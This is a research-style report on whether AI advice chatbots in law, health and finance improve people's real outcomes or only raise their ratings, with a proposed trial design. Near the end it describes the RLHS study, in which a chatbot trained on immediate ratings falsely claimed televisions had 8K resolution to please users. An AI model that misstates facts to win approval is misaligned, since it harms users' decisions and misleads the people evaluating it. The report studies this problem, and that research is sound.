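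Default judgments, which are rulings against people who did not respond or appear, are common. In 2018, over half of the debt cases brought by Philadelphia's three largest debt buyers ended this way, according to Temple University's *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases* (2023). Only about 1% of people with a default judgment ask the court to reopen the case. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that more than half of tenants in Los Angeles eviction cases filed no answer in 2023, and about a third of cases ended in default.

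What counts as a complete answer also depends on the place. Two economists who studied evictions in Memphis say in Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026) that tenants there had few legal defenses. Lawyers usually began by asking for a postponement, which gave tenants time to bargain and to apply for emergency rent money, averaging about $4,000, while that program lasted. A chatbot that explained the defenses thoroughly but left out the postponement and the money would have missed what probably mattered most.

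Current models have trouble completing long legal tasks. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark of complex legal work. Those tasks are much harder than telling a tenant when to appear in court, and a partly successful answer can still be useful. But a person without a lawyer may not notice which part is missing.

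People can also fail to use what they know. In *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers*, Greiner, Jimenez and Lupica describe a tenant who knew her legal defenses and had her evidence in her hand, but mentioned neither while negotiating in a courthouse hallway. She later explained that "it didn't come up."

### Trials of letters, websites and lawyers

Written material alone can get more people to respond to a lawsuit. In *The Problem of Default, Part I*, Greiner and Matthews (2015) randomly assigned people facing debt cases in Boston to receive one of two mailings or nothing. Each mailing roughly doubled the share of people who took part in their cases, and neither worked better than the other. Taking part doesn't guarantee a better result, but someone who never responds has little chance of one.

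A study of Arizona evictions offered fuller help but had a less encouraging result. Tenants received a link to a website where they could look up their case, investigate defenses, sign up for text reminders and fill in an answer form automatically. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025), the link had no overall effect on attendance or case outcomes.

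Some groups of tenants did worse. Hispanic tenants became more likely to receive an order to leave, and corporate landlords became less likely to drop their cases. The study suggests that the material encouraged some tenants to resist instead of paying or settling, which provoked landlords but wasn't enough to win. These results for particular groups could be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible, because advice that makes people more assertive can backfire if they can't carry it through.

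Full representation by a lawyer sometimes makes a large difference. In a trial of legal help for Massachusetts tenants facing eviction, reported in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. Yet the others could also get help with their answer forms at classes, and a lawyer could negotiate for them on the day of the hearing, but not speak for them in court.

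A companion trial in another Massachusetts court found no significant benefit from full representation over referral to a lawyer for the day (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012, *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*). It looked at who kept the home, the money involved and the burden on the court. The courts and tenants differed between the trials, so it's hard to say why the results differed. Neither trial had a group that was offered no help, so they can't show how much the limited help achieved. This gap matters here because a chatbot that helps with forms is more like the limited help than full representation.

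Well-regarded help can also make no difference to the outcome. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) describes a trial in which a respected student clinic at Harvard offered to represent some of 207 people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The offer had no significant effect on whether they won, but delayed their cases by about two weeks. A 2011 law blog post, *Iatrogenic Legal Assistance*, concluded that the offers had hurt claimants, who might be waiting for money they needed. There may have been limited room for improvement, since claimants across Massachusetts won 47% of the appeals they started themselves and 75% of those their employers started, according to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*.

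### Court cases since ChatGPT

Excluding prisoners' cases, people without lawyers filed 11.3% of civil cases in US federal courts before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. To see whether AI helped them, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, in two large categories of cases. It flagged complaints as probably AI-written if they had unusually even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and many words typical of AI. The table covers complaints filed after ChatGPT's release that did not use a standard court form.

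| | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Apparent first-time filers | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional, but judges dismissed them more often. We can conclude little from the win rates, because the 6.4% is only three wins in 47 cases. AI may have encouraged people to file weaker cases, or its users may have done worse because more of them were new to the courts. The flag is also imperfect, since some complaints filed before ChatGPT's release meet the same criteria.

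Timing could explain part of the gap in dismissals. The figures cover only finished cases, and AI use grew over the period, so the flagged cases are probably more recent on average. Recent cases are in the figures only if they ended quickly, and many of those were dismissed early. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases were still pending.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reduced this problem by looking only at how cases ended within 180 days of filing and excluding cases too recent to have had that long. It compared all cases of people without lawyers before and after AI became widely available, whether or not they had used it.

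| How the case ended | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The person without a lawyer lost | 19% | 13% |
| The person without a lawyer won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy consider the outcomes broadly unchanged. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that fewer losses and more settlements deserve more attention, but also says that economic hardship and weaker federal enforcement may have brought different cases to court. The records don't show whether a settlement was a good result or a poor one.

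This comparison could also miss a benefit. If AI helped with one case in ten and raised the settlement rate in those cases by ten percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only one point. The number of settlements also grew, from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter, because many more people filed. Some of them may have received money they would never have sought without AI, even if each case was no more likely to settle than before.

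### Reports from users and legal aid staff

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 153 accounts of AI legal advice posted on Reddit and found that good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1. But people with good results may be more likely to post, and nobody checked the results. Only 17.3% of the accounts mentioned checking the advice independently, for example with another AI model or a professional. An unchecked mistake may have looked like good advice, as inaccurate medical answers did to the lay people who trusted them.

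Style may have helped some of these people in a way that has no close counterpart in medicine, because a legal letter has to persuade an opponent as well as satisfy its sender. One landlord reportedly waived a fee minutes after receiving a lawyer-like letter that cited the law. If the formal wording persuaded the landlord, it improved the outcome, not just how good the advice looked. Users reported succeeding less often against people with lawyers (25.8%) than against people without them (50.0%), perhaps because lawyers are harder to impress, though those disputes may also have been more difficult.

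Reassurance may help people keep going, but Owens and colleagues could not tell whether it also made them less careful. In one account, ChatGPT wrongly treated a tenant's caregiver grants as income, but it also reminded the tenant in every session to call a free law firm. The reminders may have helped more than the legal analysis. Another person nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant because an AI had invented the court's address.

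Field studies with professionals have measured their work rather than their clients' results. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people in legal aid access to paid AI tools for one to two months. By the end, 90% said they were more productive, but only a quarter reported a medium or high increase, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. The researchers randomly gave some participants extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, but everyone had the AI tools, so the study had no randomized comparison with people working without AI. Higher productivity also doesn't show that more clients kept their homes or won benefits.

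*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which an AI tool made people faster and more accurate at reviewing default judgments in debt cases. Such a tool could protect people who never read any advice, because court staff could catch errors before a judgment takes effect. But the trial measured the reviewers' performance, not what happened to the debtors.

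Trials in real courts may provide better evidence. Researchers at Stanford are running one in Los Angeles that combines redesigned eviction notices with text reminders and free online access to court documents. They also plan to evaluate an AI tool that asks people about their case and directs them to suitable legal help.

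## Which outcome data would separate benefit from inflated ratings?

The most useful data would come from an experiment that randomly assigns people different wordings of the same advice, then records what they do and what happens to them. If a longer or warmer version gets higher ratings but leads to the same results, the extra points are rating inflation. Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, though researchers have tried most of its parts.

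### Writing the answers

Longer answers usually contain more facts, so the experiment has to vary length and the number of facts separately. For each question, experts would list the facts and steps the person needs, much as physicians did for the NOHARM benchmark. Researchers would then write four answers.

| | Few words | Many words |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the needed facts | Short | Padded |
| All of the needed facts | Complete but compressed | Complete |

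The padded and complete answers should be the same length, and the compressed answer should be as close in length to the short one as its extra facts allow. The padded answer about a knock to the head, which used twice as many words to give the same three warning signs, would go in the top right of the table.

Language models can do much of the writing. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a study of AI systems that grade answers, includes a prompt for lengthening an answer with relevant but redundant sentences. Shortening answers also looks feasible. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI legal research, GPT-5.5 had the second-best score with answers of about 990 words, while the wordiest model wrote about 2,320. The extra length was mostly headings, background and points that nobody disputed. The experts' answers averaged 536 words.

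Each of the four answers needs a warm and a neutral wording, which makes eight versions. Researchers should reword finished answers rather than train a model to be warm, because that training can change the model's advice. They should also check that each version keeps every fact. Sympathetic sentences add words, so the neutral version needs neutral sentences of the same length.

Readers also have to notice the difference between the wordings. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three exercise-coaching chatbots that were meant to differ only in empathy. An AI judge scored one as clearly less empathetic than the others, but participants struggled to tell them apart. Researchers should therefore test the wordings on other readers before the experiment starts. Otherwise, it could fail like the empathy course whose effects patients never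 noticed.

In simulated cases, where participants decide for an invented patient, tenant or investor, half of the answers could also contain a flaw, making 16 versions in total. Researchers could then test whether a kind tone leads people to accept bad advice as readily as good advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) gave each participant one AI answer that respected their requirements and two that each broke one of them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared advisers who argued for the right answer in all of the first four rounds with advisers who did so in half of them. Researchers would have to tell participants about the flaw afterwards so that nobody continues to believe it.

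Each person should see only one version. Li and colleagues gave every participant all three chatbots, for a week each, and acknowledged that one version could affect how a person responded to the next. Participants would rate the answer right after reading it, and the researchers would later follow up with everyone, including people who ignored the advice.

### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | If the difference brings real benefit | If it only inflates ratings |
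|---|---|---|
| Padded against short | Readers of the padded answer remember more or choose better | They rate it higher but do no better |
| Complete against compressed | Readers of the complete answer do better, perhaps because the explanations help | They rate it higher but do no better |
| Complete against padded | Readers of the complete answer do better and rate it higher | The two get similar ratings, even if the extra facts improve results |
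| Warm against neutral, sound advice | More people follow the warm answer and do better, or they feel calmer | They rate it higher but act and feel the same |
| Warm against neutral, flawed advice | Readers of the warm answer spot the flaw at least as often | They rate it higher and miss the flaw at least as often |

Both explanations can be partly true. These invented results show how the experiment would divide up a lead in ratings.

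| | Short | Padded | Compressed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Took the right action | 50% | 50% | 62% | 60% |

The complete answer is rated 1.1 points higher than the short one. Extra words account for 0.8 of those points. They add the same amount whether the answer contains some of the facts or all of them, and they don't improve anyone's decisions. The additional facts account for the other 0.3 points and lead 10 to 12 more people in every 100 to take the right action. So most of the difference in ratings is inflation, although the complete answer is better than the short one. A developer who looked only at ratings would choose the complete answer, even though the compressed one works at least as well and takes less time to read.

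### What to measure, and when

| Field | Same day | Within weeks or a few months | After six months to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Correct choice of care, such as staying at home or going to an emergency department | Prescription filled; symptoms; anxiety | Tablets collected over the year; blood pressure |
| Law | Knowing the deadline and the hearing date | Answer filed on time; appearance in court; default | Judgment; money owed; home kept or lost |
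| Finance | Fees of the chosen product | Missed payments | Total fees paid; arrears; savings |

Researchers can measure some of these outcomes right away. The experiment with two index funds showed that they can identify a worse choice by comparing fees, before the market has moved.

Records are usually better evidence than people's own reports, because someone who likes a chatbot may also exaggerate how well they followed its advice. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of chatbots that remind people to take their medicine. The average effect size was 1.14 in three trials that asked patients about their adherence, but only 0.13 in two trials that used pharmacy refill records (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.37). The chatbots and patients also differed between trials, so the measurement method may not explain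 the whole gap. Two trials that counted leftover pills found an effect of 1.05, nearly as large as in the self-reports, but pill counts can overstate adherence because patients can throw pills away.

People can follow a treatment that doesn't work, so even with an accurate record of adherence, a health trial should also measure something like blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* summarizes a six-month trial of an AI coaching app by Persell and colleagues in 333 adults with high blood pressure. People with the app became more confident about controlling their blood pressure. But their systolic pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, was only 2.0 mmHg lower than in a group that used a tracking app and a home monitor, a difference that was not statistically significant.

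Blood pressure data also need a comparison group. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* describes a Japanese trial in which average systolic pressure among users of a health app fell from 138 to 135 mmHg. The control group's results did not differ significantly from theirs, so the fall alone is not evidence that the app helped.

Trials of AI legal help should measure outcomes for everyone enrolled, including people who never go to court. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes the view that no one can yet say whether AI is producing lawsuits that would not otherwise exist. This uncertainty makes it hard to compare win rates before and after AI. A trial that randomizes people before they decide whether to sue avoids the problem because it can compare the money or homes that everyone in each group ends up with.

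Trials should also continue until the case ends, because a person can understand the case, turn up and still lose. Texas Appleseed's *Plain Language Debt Collection Letter Packet Enhances Defendant Knowledge, Engagement* describes a study in which a clearer set of letters appeared to improve people's understanding of a debt case and make them more likely to take part. That is encouraging, since 62% of Texas debt claims end in default judgments.

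Finance has the least prior research to draw on. No trial of AI advice seems to have recorded customers' fees, arrears or savings a year later. The closest precedent may be the project in which Greiner and colleagues set out to measure how self-help materials affected debt cases and the credit scores of people in financial distress. Credit scores are convenient because lenders' reports keep them up to date, but they don't measure savings.

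### Followers and non-followers

People who follow a chatbot's advice differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups could mislead, even though giving everyone the same chatbot would be cheaper. Placebo research suggests this problem, because people who took a placebo faithfully had a lower death rate than those who didn't. One study cited in *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* even linked taking a placebo faithfully to better outcomes for car and workplace accidents.

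Researchers can sometimes correct for such differences, but only with a great deal of information. The Coronary Drug Project was a trial of heart drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. In the placebo group, five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher for men who took most of their placebo than for the others. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) adjusted for 39 characteristics recorded at the start and for changes recorded at visits every four months. After adjustment, their main estimate of the gap in deaths was 0.01 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval (−12.2 to 13.2). A company that has only a user's chats could not make that correction.

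The simplest remedy is to compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they followed the advice. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* gives this comparison for clofibrate, one of the drugs in the same project. After five years, 20.0% of the men assigned to clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% of those assigned to the placebo. About a third of the men in each group had taken less than 80% of their tablets, so the comparison measures the effect of prescribing the drug, which may be smaller than the effect of taking it.

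Random assignment also makes it possible to estimate how much following the advice helped. Suppose warm wording raises the share of people who follow the advice from 50% to 60%, and the average benefit per person by 0.03 units. If the wording helps only by getting more people to follow the advice, the extra followers gained an average of 0.03/0.10 = 0.3 units each. That assumption would be reasonable for an outcome like blood pressure but wrong for anxiety, because a kind answer can calm people who then ignore its advice.

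### When a good predictor is a bad substitute

Outcomes take time to measure, so researchers often use substitutes that predict them, such as ratings or adherence. But a change that raises a substitute measure may not improve the outcome, even if the measure predicts the outcome well.

The best-known warning is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress those beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. CAST enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died during an average follow-up of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

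The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, as doctors wanted, but more than twice as many patients died. Researchers who recorded only heartbeats would have judged the drugs a success. The extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them didn't make patients safer, and the drugs evidently did some other harm.

Hospitals with better ratings also tend to perform better on technical measures, so ratings do carry information about quality. But a developer who adds kind words to a chatbot's answers may raise its ratings without improving its answers. Whether a tenant files an answer in court is much closer to the outcome of the case, but even that measure can mislead if filing provokes a landlord who would otherwise have settled.

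*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes another way this can happen, with a streaming service as its example. A change might greatly increase viewing among loyal subscribers and slightly reduce it among people who were close to leaving. Average viewing would go up, but more people would cancel. In a similar, invented example about medical advice, 80% of readers would follow a doctor's instructions whatever the tone, and a warm tone raises their ratings by 0.5 points. The other 20% find the tone patronizing, so their ratings fall by 0.2 points and 10% of them stop following the instructions. The average rating rises by 0.36 points while adherence falls by 2 percentage points.

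*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, sets a stricter test for substitute measures. People with better values on the substitute should have better outcomes, and treatments that improve the substitute more should also improve the outcome more. Establishing the second part takes many trials. For AI advice, researchers would need several experiments showing that the wordings that raised ratings most also improved results most. The eight-version design would provide several such comparisons, which is another reason to prefer it to a single comparison between a chatbot and a doctor.

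### How many people it takes

Suppose researchers want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real effect four times in five, and accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist. To compare the averages of two equal groups, they need about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² = 15.68/d²

people in each, where d is the standardized effect size.

| Effect | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| AI's lead over human advisers in rated quality of advice | 0.89 | 20 |
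| Average benefit of empathic consultations | 0.18 | 484 |
| About the average benefit of a better patient-clinician relationship | 0.10 | 1,568 |
| A reminder chatbot's effect on medicine refills | 0.05 | 6,272 |

The first figure comes from the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, and the last from a trial in the review by Chen, Fang and colleagues. Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so an outcome study can easily need 80 times as many participants as a rating study.

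The costs differ even more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* paid participants $11 for a session of about 40 minutes, so 40 raters would cost $440. Li and colleagues paid each participant $60 for six weeks. At that rate, two groups of 1,568 would cost about $188,000, not including the cost of collecting medical records. This largely explains why rating studies are common and outcome studies are rare.

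In the design with eight versions, half of the participants get many words and half get few, half get all the facts and half get some, and half get warm wording and half neutral. Researchers can therefore use the same 3,136 people, 392 per version, to test all three features for an effect of 0.1, provided that each feature has about the same effect whatever the others are. They would need about 12,500 people to test that assumption, for example by detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effect of warmth on short answers and its effect on long ones. Comparing two particular versions, such as padded and short, would take 1,568 people per version.

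### Cost, delay, ethics and noise

Using existing records can keep the cost of measuring outcomes down. The refill trial used pharmacy data to follow 4,640 people for 12 months. On average, patients with the chatbot had medicine available on 63.0% of days, compared with 60.6% for the others. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Court dockets already record filings, appearances and judgments. Text is also cheap to deliver. According to Harvard Law School's *Drawn to Action*, researchers trying to reduce defaults in debt cases chose letters because they had addresses but no phone numbers, and because courts could afford to send letters to everyone. A chatbot company could vary its chatbot's wording at almost no cost, but would need users' permission to link their chats to medical, legal or bank records.

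Delay is a stronger objection, since a chatbot tested today may be obsolete before anyone can count a year's savings. But the experiment tests wordings, which researchers can keep fixed and developers can reproduce in later models. Researchers can also report results in stages, with decisions on the first day and savings at the end. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how online platforms deal with the same problem, describes the surrogate index, which predicts the long-run result from several early measures and the participants' characteristics. An advice trial could combine understanding, the action taken and the first refill in the same way. CAST is a reason to keep checking such predictions against final outcomes for at least some participants.

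Ethical limits restrict some versions more than others. Nobody should give a real patient flawed advice, or leave out a warning sign to see what happens. In real cases, the short and padded answers could omit only facts that people can safely do without or will soon learn from someone else. The other comparisons are easier to justify, because nobody knows whether people do better with complete or compressed answers, or with warm or neutral ones. An independent board can also watch the results and stop a trial early, as happened with the two drugs in CAST. Courts already allow some experiments of this kind, such as the trial of redesigned eviction notices that Stanford University (2026) describes.

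Outcomes are noisy because so much besides the advice affects them. In the exercise study by Li and colleagues, people's reported steps rose by an average of 99 a day over a week with the most empathetic chatbot and fell by 96 with the least, but the margins of error were 824 and 1,346. Only 13 of the 33 people who started provided usable data. Half of those who dropped out had last talked to the least empathetic chatbot and 17% to the most empathetic one. If warmth keeps people in a study, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, so researchers should find out what happened to those who left. Records help too, because they cover people who have stopped answering messages.

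Measuring people beforehand can remove much of the noise. Before the conversation, Maier and colleagues asked the participants who would receive advice how much they planned to donate. Judging from the published statistics, those plans explained about 69% of the variation in final donations, which would cut the sample needed from 1,568 to about 490 per group. Few outcomes are that predictable, but last year's blood pressure or savings should still help considerably in predicting this year's.

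In the app trial by Persell and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on blood pressure ran from a reduction of 4.9 mmHg to an increase of 0.8 mmHg, so the trial neither established nor ruled out a benefit. Detecting a true reduction of 2 mmHg with 80% power would have required roughly 1,200 people, but only 297 finished.

### Ratings given with hindsight

Another approach is to collect ratings only after people know how things turned out. Delayed ratings are not enough by themselves. In the British trial of personal advice, people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies also said weeks later that the advice had made them feel better. But ratings made with hindsight could still be more useful for training chatbots.

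Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches them to give answers that people rate highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025) that this can reward a chatbot for making users too optimistic, because users rate the advice before they find out whether it was good. They tested a remedy with a shopping chatbot. During training, a second AI model played the customer and chose what to buy. The simulated customer rated the chatbot only after a simulation showed whether the product met the customer's needs.

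When simulated customers rated the chatbot immediately, its ratings rose during training while the customers' actual results got worse. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two of the televisions had it, although neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said none of the televisions met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. In the table, a purchase scores −1 if the product lacked what the person needed and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable one. Buying nothing scores 0.

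| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two chatbots almost the same, so those ratings would not have shown which was better. Once people knew the result, the first chatbot's rating fell by 1.09 points, which is a fairly direct measure of how inflated it had been. The hindsight-trained chatbot also gave more truthful answers on a general test it had not trained for, averaging 0.50 compared with 0.43 for the first chatbot and 0.44 for the original model.

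This is good evidence that the timing of ratings matters, but the setting suited the method. Each customer had one clear requirement, and participants learned at once whether the product met it. The effect on the value of decisions was therefore large (d of about 0.8), and 100 people per chatbot were plenty to detect it. The study used two small and now old models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and varied neither length nor warmth. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

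With this method, the chatbot can't improve its score by influencing the customer's expectations, because the simulated result comes from a model that isn't given the chatbot's answer. Even a flawed simulation therefore doesn't reward the chatbot for sounding more optimistic than the facts justify.

But a simulation can only show consequences that its makers know how to predict. One built on what cardiologists believed before CAST would have shown patients surviving because they took the drugs, and would have trained a chatbot to recommend them. A simulation also has to predict what people do with advice. In the British trial with medical scenarios, AIs playing patients named a relevant condition far more often than real people using the same chatbots. If simulated patients never miss the important sentence in a long answer, the simulation will underrate compressed or well-organized answers.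 Developers could measure such errors using results from real people, for example by comparing the predicted and actual shares of patients who fill a prescription after reading each version.
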